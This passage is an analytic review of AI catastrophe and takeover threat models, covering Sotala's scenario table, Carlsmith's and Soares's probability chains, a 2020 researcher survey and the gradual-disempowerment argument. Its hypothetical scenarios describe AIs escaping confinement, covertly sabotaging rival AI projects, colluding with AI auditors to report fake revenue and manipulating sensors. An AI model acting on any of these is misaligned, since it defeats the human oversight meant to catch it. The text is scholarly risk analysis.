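- **Source of capability.** Hardware overhang, speed explosion, intelligence explosion, collective takeoff, a gradual shift in power, or one of the four entries for crucial capabilities.
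- **Way to autonomy.** The AI escapes through social manipulation or a technical weakness. Or somebody releases it for economic, criminal or ethical reasons, out of desperation, or from confidence that it is too weak to do harm or has good values. Or it stays confined but is effectively in control.
- **Number of AIs.** One or several.

Sotala then builds four example scenarios by choosing an entry from each dimension:

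| Scenario | Advantage | Threshold | Source of capability | Way to autonomy | AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classic takeover | Decisive | High | Intelligence explosion | Escape | One |
| The gradual takeover | Major | High | Gradual shift in power | Release for economic reasons | Several |
| The wars of the desperate AIs | Major | Low | Crucial capabilities | Escape | Several |
| Is humanity feeling lucky? | Decisive | High | Crucial capabilities | Confined but in control | One |

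The classic takeover, the single story of the early discussion, is just one combination among many in this table.

The gradual takeover extends the gradual route from Sotala's first post until AIs make all the decisions. People know this is risky, but they have built too much around the AIs to stop, and the AIs bring in profits and are very good at giving people nice things. Sotala's sketch ends while the AIs still serve people. He gives these AIs only a major advantage, which is odd, since AIs that made every decision would seem close to dominating the world.

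One reader of Sotala's site compared AI to the global economy, which people created and maintain but don't really control. Nor do they know how it will react to what they do. The reader asked how far the economy could already count as an AI. The comparison shows that losing control of something powerful isn't enough to cause a catastrophe. But an economy depends on people to do the work and the buying, whereas the AIs in Sotala's scenario might not need them.

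The "wars of the desperate AIs" scenario follows from the argument about rivals. Many developers build AIs that don't share human values and aren't yet very capable. Many of these AIs reason that some other prototype may be stronger, so they turn on humanity even though they expect to fail. People eventually contain them, but some do catastrophic damage first. This scenario is the furthest from the classic takeover because no AI has to be superintelligent or succeed in taking over. It has two weaknesses. The AIs have to be strong enough to kill ten million people but too weak to take over the world, and the early failures would warn everyone about the remaining AIs.

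In the last scenario, Google lets an AI adviser guide its product launches and strategy. The advice makes Google more powerful, and the company starts to take questionable actions that society can no longer stop. The AI also writes hard-to-understand code that detects other AI projects and subtly sabotages them until Google is the dominant power in the world.

An adviser usually needs people to act on its advice, but the code gets around this limit because Google's employees would run it without knowing everything it does. The AI would find it much harder to steer a company that had competent people check all such code before using it. As in the gradual takeover, Sotala explains how an AI could gain power but not what it does with that power, and the sketch ends before anyone has died.

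### Why 324 combinations are not 324 chances

The table lists nine sources of capability and nine ways to autonomy. With two levels of advantage, and either one AI or several, the number of combinations is

9 × 9 × 2 × 2 = 324

Dividing the thresholds simply into low and high would double this to 648.

Eighteen of the combinations make no sense because they pair a collective takeoff, which needs a community of AIs, with a single AI. Removing them leaves 306. Others are strange but possible, such as one in which an AI gains power gradually by running companies but still has to escape from a box. The two levels of advantage also overlap, because an AI that could dominate the world could also cause a catastrophe.

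The total depends on how finely Sotala divided each dimension, and it can grow without the world becoming more dangerous. Naming one more crucial capability would bring it to 360 combinations, while treating the two kinds of misplaced confidence as one would bring it to 288. He also said that the routes can occur together. If any mixture of the nine sources can occur with any mixture of the nine ways to autonomy, the total passes one million.

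Treating the combinations as independent chances leads to absurd results. If each of the 324 had an independent 1% chance, the probability of at least one occurring would be about 96%. A critic who found every combination far-fetched would seem to have to accept that disaster was almost certain, just because the table was long.

A better way to use the table is to treat each combination as a description of how a catastrophe might happen, and to remove any overlaps. The probabilities of the combinations then add up to the total probability of catastrophe. If the total is 5%, the average combination has a probability of about 0.015%. Dividing the combinations more finely makes each one less likely but doesn't change the total.

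Each combination is also a conjunction. Like the mixed models in the EA Forum entry, Sotala's table joins some conditions by "and" and others by "or":

catastrophe = (any source of capability) and (any way to autonomy) and (the AI acts harmfully)

The long lists can make the first two conditions very likely, but they add little to the probability of the third, which limits the total probability just as an unlikely condition at the top of Barrett and Baum's tree does. The two levels of advantage and the number of AIs mostly describe what the resulting danger looks like, and don't add further ways for any of these conditions to hold.

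A longer list can still justify raising an estimate that left something out. Someone who put the risk at 2% after considering only the classic takeover should raise that figure after learning of a gradual takeover that seems at all plausible. The increase depends on how plausible the new scenario is, not on how many rows it adds.

This is also a reason to try to make such lists complete. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* says that people can't know the future directly but can map it with exhaustive taxonomies, and it mentions Sotala's earlier posts as part of that effort. Sotala's list of ways to gain an advantage, which the anthology's reviewer called exhaustive, is exhaustive only because it includes "something else" to cover whatever he didn't think of. Nobody can design a safeguard against an unspecified way of gaining an advantage.

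### Which safeguards would help

Sotala concludes that each scenario needs its own assessment of how plausible it is and which safeguards would best prevent it. Of his four examples, perfect confinement would stop the classic takeover and the wars of the desperate AIs, but not the gradual takeover or Google's adviser.

After Sotala published his summary in February 2018, a reader using the name TurnTrout asked whether he meant to persuade people who complained of burdensome details, or to point out that some safeguards could stop a "dumb" AI even if they were useless against a superintelligence. Sotala answered that he meant both.

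TurnTrout also asked what those safeguards might be if nobody had found a formal way to give AIs the right values. If people thought that an AGI had a 90% chance of leading to a decisive advantage and a 10% chance of leading to a major one, what should they spend 10% of their safety resources on?

Sotala assumed that useful measures existed but said "it feels hard to know what exactly they might be", because too much depended on how society and technology developed. If many corporations started to run their daily business with early forms of AGI, some kind of regulation might help. But even then, the regulation would have to get a lot of details right, and he said he wasn't an expert and didn't know most of them.

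His answer is candid, but it limits the chapter's practical value. If the right safeguard depends on which scenario is coming, readers can't learn where to start from a table of possible scenarios. Dividing resources in proportion to probability, as in TurnTrout's example, isn't clearly right either. Extinction would kill about 800 times as many people as a disaster that only just reached Sotala's threshold, which is a reason to focus on the decisive case. But a weaker AI may take far fewer resources to stop.

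Another reader, Gordon Seidoh Worley, saw a more modest use for the scenarios. Reading about a dangerous pattern may help people recognise it when they are in one, especially if the change is slow and hard to notice until it is too late. The gradual takeover is the clearest example, since nothing in it looks like an attack.

A few years later, a reader called MichaelA suggested a safeguard that doesn't depend on guessing the right scenario. Sotala had pointed out that the danger from an AI depends on the world's defences. MichaelA inferred that reducing humanity's general vulnerabilities, for example to biological attack or nuclear war, would also reduce the risk from AI, because an AI pursuing its own goals might use these weapons. He wasn't sure how much this should change anyone's priorities. Better defences against disease would help whether an AI had escaped, its owner had released it,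 or a terrorist was using it, though an AI with several crucial capabilities might choose a different weapon.

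## Carlsmith's chain of six premises and Soares's opposing model

Sotala described many routes to catastrophe without giving any of them a probability. Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, instead divided one argument for catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, thought the resulting overall probability was much too low, partly because of the method.

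### Six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Power is useful for almost any objective, so an APS system with a badly chosen objective may try to gain power in ways nobody intended. Carlsmith calls such a system misaligned.

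The premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

1. **It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.** This comes from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress.
2. **There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.** The main way this could be false is that collections of specialised systems do the work just as well.
3. **It is much harder to build aligned APS systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use: 40%.** He expected perfect alignment to be very difficult, but was less sure about systems that only have to behave well in the situations they actually meet.
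4. **Some of these systems seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.** That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He expected earlier, smaller failures to serve as warnings, but not every developer to heed them.
5. **The power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.** People might still bring the systems under control after the first trillion dollars of damage.
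6. **This is an existential catastrophe: 95%.** By this he means a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to humanity.

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%

which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. Most of the safety in this estimate comes from the first three premises, since there is a 79% chance that at least one of them is false. If all three are true, the chance of catastrophe is about one in four. A reader who now considers APS systems certain by 2070, and keeps the other five numbers, gets 7.9%.

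In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note doesn't give new numbers for the separate premises, but raising each of the first five by only about a seventh, for example from 65% to 74% or from 40% to 46%, is enough to double the overall estimate.

Carlsmith called his estimates "unstable". His overall probability was about 1% when he used low values for all six premises and about 40% when he used high ones. If every premise had the same probability, that probability would be 46% for a total of 1% and 86% for a total of 40%, so moderate disagreement about each premise can lead to a very large disagreement about the conclusion.

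### Why he used a chain, and what it leaves out

Carlsmith wanted to make disagreement more productive. Two people who both say "significant risk" may mean very different risks, but if they put numbers on the same six premises, they can see where they differ. The premises also matched how he divided his own uncertainty. If he learned that one of them was false, he would be much less worried, at least for the next half-century.

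The chain is much less specific than the classic takeover story. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion, a hard takeoff or a single dominant AI, and many competing systems could satisfy the fifth premise together. Carlsmith lists ways these systems might gain power, including hacking, earning money, hiring people, influencing politics and developing new weapons. Each is an alternative way to satisfy a premise, so the chain already contains many implicit disjunctions.

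He deliberately left out several other kinds of catastrophe:

- AI gives too much power to the wrong people.
- Misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe without seeking power.
- The catastrophe happens after 2070.

The chain therefore excludes the terrorist who uses an AI to design a virus, and a disaster that kills ten million people but leaves humanity in control. It also excludes some catastrophes of the kind Carlsmith was studying. Somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives of the second premise, or accidentally release a misaligned one that didn't look attractive to use. So Carlsmith called the product of the premises' probabilities a lower bound and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for such cases.

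He also worried that a long list of premises might bias the result, so he rewrote the argument with only three: APS systems become feasible (65%), alignment is much harder than building something misaligned but attractive (35%), and misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%, again about 5%. The shorter argument requires less, so its probability should be at least as high as the longer one's. The drop from 5.1% is well within the uncertainty he admitted to, but it shows how hard it is to keep such estimates consistent.

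### The multiple-stage fallacy

In an August 2015 article, the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him a 2% chance of winning it, which implies an average probability of about 52% per stage. Trump won the nomination. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, by Yudkowsky, uses the article as its main example of an error that Yudkowsky had earlier called the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy".

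The most important cause of the error, according to Yudkowsky (quoted in Kaufman 2016, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*), is that people fail to use conditional probabilities. To judge the fourth stage, a forecaster should imagine that Trump has already passed the first three and consider what that would imply about Trump and the voters. Forecasters can easily picture the fourth stage as it looks today instead. People also overlook ways a candidate could skip a stage, and they are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%.

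A made-up example shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong candidate has a 95% chance of passing each of six stages, and a weak one has a 10% chance. Before the race, the candidate's chance of passing each stage is 52.5%, and multiplying six of those together gives 2%. But a candidate who passes the first stage is probably strong, so the chance of passing the second is 87%, and after two passes the chance of passing the third is 94%. Multiplying the correct conditional probabilities gives a 37% chance of passing all six.

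Assigning such high numbers can look reckless. In late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that this implies something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Readers who have learned that people are usually overconfident might lower both numbers. If they do this at every stage of a long list, they can make almost anything look improbable.

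Trump's victory doesn't prove that Silver was wrong, since events with a probability of 2% sometimes happen. The fallacy is a mistake in choosing the numbers, not in multiplying them.

### Soares on the same premises

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, accused Carlsmith of something close to this fallacy. People who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps tend to put each near 50%, which pushes the total towards 1 in 2^n. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method.

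Soares then gave his own numbers for Carlsmith's premises:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Alignment is much harder | 40% | 90% |
| More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **69%** |

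Soares gave the premises in the three-premise version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He thought the true figure was higher, partly because the chain leaves out some catastrophes and partly because he suspected that he, too, had set the later probabilities too low.

The length of the chain explains little of the disagreement. Changing the number of premises moved Soares's estimate by only 8 percentage points, while he and Carlsmith are more than 60 points apart on either version. Carlsmith's estimate barely moved, but this is weaker evidence because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent. A chain can also produce a high total, and Soares got 69% from one.

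Carlsmith and Soares differ most on how difficult alignment is and how well people could recover from a serious failure. Soares thought an AI with good enough understanding might design microscopic machines that spread unnoticed and then kill everyone at once. He thought few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to do this, so humanity might never get a large warning. He also doubted that a warning would help much, arguing that the COVID-19 pandemic cost about $10 trillion and still didn't lead the world to ban risky research that makes viruses more dangerous.

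Carlsmith found the COVID example fairly compelling, but pointed out how strongly the public reacted to much smaller nuclear accidents such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thought that if an AI killed 50 million people before being stopped, countries might ban research or even threaten to bomb each other's computing centres. The training pauses of 2026 give each man some support, since the companies paused after much smaller incidents, but only briefly.

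### In defence of the chain

In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith accepts that people can choose bad conditional probabilities, but not that long chains are always misleading. Some predictions do require many things to happen. His example is the claim that a person will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Anyone judging that claim ought to split it into parts. The skill is in finding the divisions the subject actually has without adding more.

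When several steps share a cause, Carlsmith recommends making that cause a premise. If Trump's chances at every stage depend on whether he is a very effective campaigner, a forecaster should estimate the probability that he is one, and also allow for the possibility that he wins without being one. For AI, Carlsmith suggests that a fast takeoff or general incompetence in society might connect several premises. But he sees little connection between how soon AI arrives, how hard alignment is and how well society responds.

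He also doubted that his premises missed most of the danger. Nearly every story of AI taking power from humanity involves a trillion dollars of damage and a hard alignment problem, so those two premises exclude few alternatives. The total risk would be more than 10%, rather than his 5%, only if the missing routes made up more than half of it.

Shortening the argument can also introduce error. A premise such as "misaligned systems will cause an existential catastrophe" can hide several steps that all have to happen, so a reader may assign it too high a probability. A bias in one method also does not show that another method is better. If a forecaster raises every low product because it might be a case of the fallacy, the chain no longer has any influence on the answer.

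### A chain on one side is a set of alternatives on the other

To counter framing effects, Carlsmith had also restated his argument as a case for survival. Humanity avoids this catastrophe if APS systems aren't feasible, or nobody has strong incentives to build them, or alignment isn't much harder, or any other premise fails. The probability of avoiding it comes to 95%. Soares objected that this only inverts the same model. The 95% is 100% minus the original 5%, so it can't serve as a check on that estimate.

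A better check, he argued, is to write survival as a chain. Suppose humanity survives only if three conditions hold:

survival = C1 and C2 and C3

Ruin then follows if any one of them fails:

ruin = (not C1) or (not C2) or (not C3)

If the three conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance of holding, the probability of survival is 0.5³, or 12.5%, and the probability of ruin is 87.5%. If ruin required all three conditions instead, its probability would be 12.5%. Someone who answers "50%" to every question can therefore arrive at either figure for ruin, depending only on which outcome requires all three conditions.

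Comparing the two chains can also expose a mistake. Someone who accepts a three-step chain for ruin and another for survival, and assigns 50% to every step, has given each outcome a probability of 12.5%. But one of the two must happen, so the total should be 100%, not 25%. Some of the probabilities must be too low, or at least one of the chains must include steps that aren't necessary.

In Soares's example of a survival chain, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. If the chances of these are 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity has a 22.5% chance of survival. He stressed that these weren't his own numbers.

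Carlsmith found the example helpful, but questioned whether humanity needs all three conditions to survive. For instance, a less competent field might still solve an easy problem, and people might succeed in under 20 years. If humanity always survives when all three conditions hold, and has a 30% chance of surviving when at least one fails, its overall chance of survival rises from 22.5% to about 46%.

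### Soares's 2022 model

A year later, in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), Soares built a longer survival chain and adopted its conclusion. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. People had told him that he seemed to think catastrophe would come about through an unlikely course of events. He answered that survival is the unlikely result, because few possible outcomes avoid ruin.

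His list contains sixteen conditions in three groups:

- **The state of the world.** There has to be a way of using an early, controllable AGI to prevent other AIs from destroying the world, and a leading organisation has to know of it and accept it. The organisation needs enough time to build and align the system. This probably means that it is years ahead of everyone else, or that all its rivals are cautious too. Governments must not get in the way.
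- **Technical work on alignment.** The people doing this work must have real influence on how AGI develops. They have to notice every deadly problem early enough to solve it, work productively, and be able to build on each other's results or have a lot of time. Much of this has to happen before there is an AGI to study, unless the world can hold off using a dangerous one.
- **The organisation that builds AGI.** Its teams must care about alignment in the right way. Its management has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure. Staff must notice warning signs and may need a lot of influence to get anyone to act on them. The team mustn't split up, and neither its technology nor its important insights may leak to competitors.

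Soares didn't give the sixteen conditions separate probabilities. If they were independent, a chance of about 87% for each would put survival at 10% and ruin at 90%. But if they all held or failed together, the chance of survival would be about 87%.

Soares anticipated the charge that he was committing the same fallacy in reverse. He agreed that the conditions are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is, and that survival is therefore more likely than multiplying their probabilities would suggest. Adding more problems to the list can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He also conceded that a very good technical solution might make some of the other conditions unnecessary.

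But he thought humanity was incompetent. His main evidence was the US government's response to COVID-19. He says it banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. This judgement matters far more than the length of the list. Suppose the chance of survival is 80% if humanity is competent and 1% if it isn't. If the chance of competence is 10%, the chance of ruin is 91%. Raising the chance of competence to 50% lowers the chance of ruin to about 60%.

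### How this differs from Sotala's argument

Sotala and Soares both call the danger disjunctive, but they describe different kinds of alternatives. Sotala lists events that could lead to catastrophe, and no catastrophe occurs if none of these routes is completed. His argument doesn't assume that safety is a narrow target, and it remains valid even if the total risk is only 2%.

Soares lists things that people have to achieve to avoid ruin. In his model, once AGI arrives, failing at any one of them leads to ruin without any other special event. He therefore has to show that each condition is necessary for survival, which is a much stronger claim than Sotala's that each route is sufficient for catastrophe. A single plausible way to survive without one of the conditions weakens Soares's claim.

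MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) later used "disjunctive" in yet another way, to describe the claim that an AGI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans. For example, either greater speed or greater mathematical ability might be enough by itself. Like the seven kinds of seed AI in Barrett and Baum's tree, these advantages make only one step towards catastrophe more likely.

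### Objections to the survival chain

A reader commenting on Soares's post pointed out that the list omits a premise, that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity. The reader added that an AI may do things people don't want without causing extinction. The objection is serious because a failed condition leads to ruin only if something then destroys or disempowers humanity. In the model with three conditions at 50% each, if failure led to ruin only half the time, the chance of ruin would fall from 87.5% to about 44%.

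In reply, a defender of the post argued that evolution never selected human brains for science, so machines designed for it should be able to do far better. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, needed about 72 hours of playing against itself to surpass what people had learned about the board game Go in 2,500 years. The defender admitted that this was only a hint. Go has fixed rules and a computer can easily play it millions of times, whereas an AI fighting humanity would have to act in a world that it can't simulate perfectly and that people still largely control.

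Another reader complained that Soares had ignored warning shots, slow takeoffs and the possibility that AGI is further away than he thinks. This is only partly fair, because Soares did discuss warning shots. He called the hope that they would alarm people into acting wishful thinking, again because of the response to COVID-19. The defender added that the post was for people who didn't understand why Soares called the risk disjunctive. That explains why the post gives little evidence, but a sceptic would need more.

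The forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, explained why estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070 made him uneasy. When a chain like Carlsmith's gives a low probability, he wrote, the method may be biased, or the catastrophe may really need several steps. A careful reader should give both explanations some weight. He felt pressure in his social circle to treat Soares's comments as having established that the method was biased.

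Sempere also distrusted long arguments built on imprecise concepts, whichever side they supported. He compared them to the case for taxing land value. Owners can't change the amount of land, so in theory the tax doesn't distort their decisions. In practice, somebody has to estimate what the land would be worth without the owner's improvements, and the conclusion may no longer hold. Terms such as "AGI" and "alignment" might cause similar problems.

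His third concern was that people who find AI risk convincing spend years improving the arguments for it, while those who find it absurd work on other things. The published arguments can therefore look more one-sided than they would if both groups had worked equally hard. This is a reason to be less confident in the arguments, though it doesn't show an error in any of them.

One reply distinguished between claims that Sempere's circle might have been mixing up. Its writer found Soares's case convincing and agreed that multiplying the probabilities of stages is often unreliable, but did not think Soares had proved AI risk disjunctive beyond reasonable dispute, or that people could assume this without examining the structure of the problem. The two therefore held similar views on method.

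Sempere replied that Soares had listed what he thought survival requires but had given little argument for it. He also doubted that the COVID-19 response was a good guide, because the US Department of Defense, which he considered much more competent, would probably deal with a threat from AGI. Another commenter observed that even if an AI has many ways to attempt a takeover, people have many ways to stop one, such as cutting the AI's power supply, and some of these might work against most of its plans.

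Sempere estimated about a 40% chance that APS systems would become feasible by 2070 and about a 10% chance of doom. If doom requires such systems, these estimates imply a 25% chance of doom once they are feasible. That is about three times the chance implied by Carlsmith's original numbers, even though Sempere thought the risk was more conjunctive than disjunctive.

### What "and" or "or" can settle

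*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* compares the bias Soares saw in Carlsmith's chain with an opposite bias in lists of alternatives. Avoiding extreme probabilities lowers the result of a chain but raises the result of a list. Suppose someone considers twenty independent routes to disaster and gives each one 5%, because lower numbers seem overconfident. The total probability of disaster is then about 64%, but if the right figure for each route is 0.5%, the true total is under 10%.

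The form of a model therefore shows in which direction a timid forecaster is likely to go wrong, but with three independent conditions, either form can give almost any answer:

| Chance of each condition | Ruin, if ruin needs all three | Ruin, if survival needs all three |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 99% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 51% | 49% |
| 95% | 86% | 14% |

The choice of form depends on whether each condition really is necessary, which is a factual question about AI and the people who build it. Someone who accepted all sixteen of Soares's conditions as necessary and independent, but wanted to keep Carlsmith's 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, would have to give each condition a probability of about 99.7%. Hardly anyone could defend that for a claim such as "no important insight leaks to a competitor". Carlsmith can hold his view only because he thinks people might survive a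 leak, a short deadline or a mediocre research field. Whether they could depends on how hard alignment turns out to be and how much damage a misaligned system can do before people stop it.

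## How researchers spread probability across scenarios

Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is. Researchers can also disagree about which catastrophe to expect, and this matters for the complaint that AI risk rests on one story. If most researchers had the classic takeover in mind, refuting that scenario would remove most of their reason to worry.

### The survey of 2020

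For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent an online questionnaire to 135 researchers in August 2020, most of them at organisations that work on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied (56%).

Earlier surveys had asked for the overall chance of disaster. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Müller and Bostrom surveyed 550 people between 2012 and 2014. Those in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI gave an existential catastrophe a probability of around 20%, and technical researchers around 7%. Clarke and colleagues instead told their respondents to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among six explanations:

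- **Superintelligence.** A single AI with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- **Influence-seeking AIs.** Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence. Once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- **Easy-to-measure goals.** AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
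- **War.** People fight a war that would not have been an existential catastrophe without AI.
- **Misuse.** Somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war.
- **Other scenarios.**

The second and third come from Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*.

No scenario dominated. The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the mean was between 15% and 18%. "Other scenarios" received the most, with a median of 20% and a mean of 25%. (The medians add up to less than 100% because a few very high answers raise a mean but not a median.)

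On average, respondents assigned 16% of the total risk to the superintelligence scenario, so ruling that scenario out would still leave about five-sixths of the risk. This is good evidence that the field as a whole does not depend on one story. The answers don't measure the size of the risk, since a respondent who thought catastrophe almost impossible could give the same answers as one who expected it.

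Most respondents divided their probability among the scenarios, but not evenly and not in the same way. The averages alone could not show this, because six equal camps, each certain of a different scenario, would have produced similar ones, with a mean of about 17% for every scenario. Clarke and colleagues therefore measured how far the answers lay from the mean. With six such camps, the average distance would have been about 28 percentage points, but the actual figure was between 9 and 18 points, depending on the scenario. For every scenario, at least one person gave 70% or more, and 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two of the six.

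The researchers weren't confident in their answers either. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (numbers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die). People this unsure may lean towards splitting probability evenly, at about 17% for each of the form's six boxes, so some of the balance between scenarios may come from the form itself.

The "other" category is hard to interpret. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind. Most of these had no public write-up, though a few were variations on the named ones. In the discussion under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a reader objected that the questionnaire combined disasters from using too much AI with disasters from using too little. Clarke and colleagues agreed, and said they should have stated this. They also warned that the scenarios were not cleanly exclusive and that readers should take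 the results "with a grain of salt".

The respondents had chosen to work on AI risk, and their answers are now six years old and predate ChatGPT. Even then, 69% had already lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. No later survey appears to have put the same question to a comparable group. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* used the 2020 survey as a starting point for a catalogue of disasters that people cause with AI, as opposed to disasters that AIs cause on their own. It lists biological weapons and cyberattacks as the main near-term concerns.

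### Seven takeovers sorted by three variables

The median respondent gave the first three scenarios, in which misaligned AIs take control, a combined probability of 50%. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) covers seven scenarios of this kind, which three variables are enough to tell apart. It defines a takeover as a situation where AIs make the most consequential decisions about the future and have goals that are undesirable by human standards.

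Speed is whether AI capabilities suddenly improve much faster than past progress would suggest. Polarity is whether one AI takes over or many do. The last variable is the kind of misalignment. In outer misalignment, developers train an AI towards a badly chosen objective and it learns that objective. In inner misalignment, it learns a different goal during training. Clarke and Martin compare inner misalignment to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced people who care about many other things.

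| Scenario | Speed | AIs | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box (the classic takeover) | Fast | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash economy | Fast | Several | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Production web | Slow | Many | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Slow | Many | Inner |
| Soft takeoff to a decisive strategic advantage | Slow | One | Outer or inner |

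In the flash economy, a scenario by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, a breakthrough lets people build AIs that can plan far ahead and act on their own. Several become superintelligent within months. This is fast by any historical standard but slow enough for the new capabilities to spread, so no single AI dominates. Each AI runs much of one industry, such as construction or telecoms, and its goal is to maximise production there, as its makers intended. At some point the AIs divide the Earth and the space above it among themselves to avoid conflict.

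In the first year, many people get free housing and food, and the AIs shape the news to keep people happy. By the second year, everyone depends on the machine economy, countries that try to slow it down fall behind, and nobody can overcome the factories' defences. The AIs then gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need.

Christiano's "another (outer) alignment failure story" has no such jump. AIs improve gradually and spread through society, and their objective is to make the world look good to human judges. Problems appear early, as when a factory's AI colludes with its AI auditors and reports revenue that doesn't exist. People respond sensibly by adding sensors and penalising collusion, and the visible problems go away. But as the AIs get more capable, controlling what the sensors show becomes easier than improving the world. In the end they kill or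 disempower everybody, because people might otherwise interfere with what the sensors show.

More time would be valuable in the first scenario, but in the second, people have time and spend it on repairs that hide the real fault. Clarke and Martin allow that such repairs may be enough if alignment problems can be fixed piece by piece. Otherwise, the repairs postpone the disaster until the AIs are stronger.

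They also point out that a worse objective usually gives people more warning. In Critch's production web, a slower variant of the flash economy, the AIs maximise output without trying to please anyone. Accidents are more frequent and more serious as a result, so only unusually strong competition would explain why people carry on. A sceptic can ask of any slow scenario why people would continue despite the warnings.

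The last row of the table, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo described, is the hardest to judge. In it, AI spreads through the economy before one system pulls ahead. Whether a system can pull ahead depends on whether copying between rivals speeds up along with research. If only research speeds up, a one-year lead might equal a century of progress at today's pace. If copying speeds up by the same factor, a one-year lead will be as hard to get as a hundred-year lead is today.

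All seven scenarios involve highly capable AIs with bad goals. Reliable, cheap alignment methods would therefore prevent most or all of them, however different they look in the table.

### Disempowerment without a takeover

A route to disaster that stays open even with good progress on alignment would add more to the disjunctive argument than an eighth row in that table. In *Position*, a machine learning conference paper, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue for such a route, which they call gradual disempowerment. It requires neither a sudden jump in AI ability nor an AI that plots against anyone.

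Sotala's gradual route left open why AIs that had taken over people's work would stop serving them. Kulveit and colleagues' explanation is that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they can't function without them. The argument then runs as follows:

1. AI becomes a better substitute for human labour and thinking, and firms, media and governments replace people with it.
2. These institutions lose a reason to look after people. A government that lives on taxes has to keep its taxpayers productive, for example, while one that lives on oil revenue can afford to neglect them. Kulveit and colleagues use such "rentier states" as a precedent.
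3. Formal controls such as voting and consumer choice get weaker too. People still vote and shop, but with less economic weight, and in a culture that AIs increasingly produce.
4. AIs pursue the institutions' goals more effectively than people did, including where those goals already differ from what people want.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in another. Economic power buys political influence and shapes culture, and culture in turn affects how people vote and spend.
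6. Eventually people have too little influence left to reverse the process.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* presents a simpler version as a flowchart, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford basic necessities. No single system causes the harm, so much of the prevention has to happen outside the laboratory, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are still met.

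### Would aligned AIs prevent it?

The main objection to *Gradual disempowerment* is that AIs which faithfully serve their users would stop the process it describes. Several critics made this argument in an online discussion of the paper. People don't want to become powerless, so if they can ask an AI what is going to happen and it tells them they are about to lose control of their government, they will ask what to do about it, and the AI will help. On this view, a person with a good AI adviser ends up powerless only if the adviser wasn't really aligned.

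One critic added that somebody must end up with the money. If AIs run every company, shareholders still own the companies and collect the profits, as they do now from companies they barely understand. Politicians could win elections by promising to stop building "gold statues in favor of AI gods" while people starve. The likely result would be a small group of very powerful humans, which is a different disaster from the one in the paper. The critic asked for a concrete story, plausible at every step, in which power goes to AIs and not to any human.

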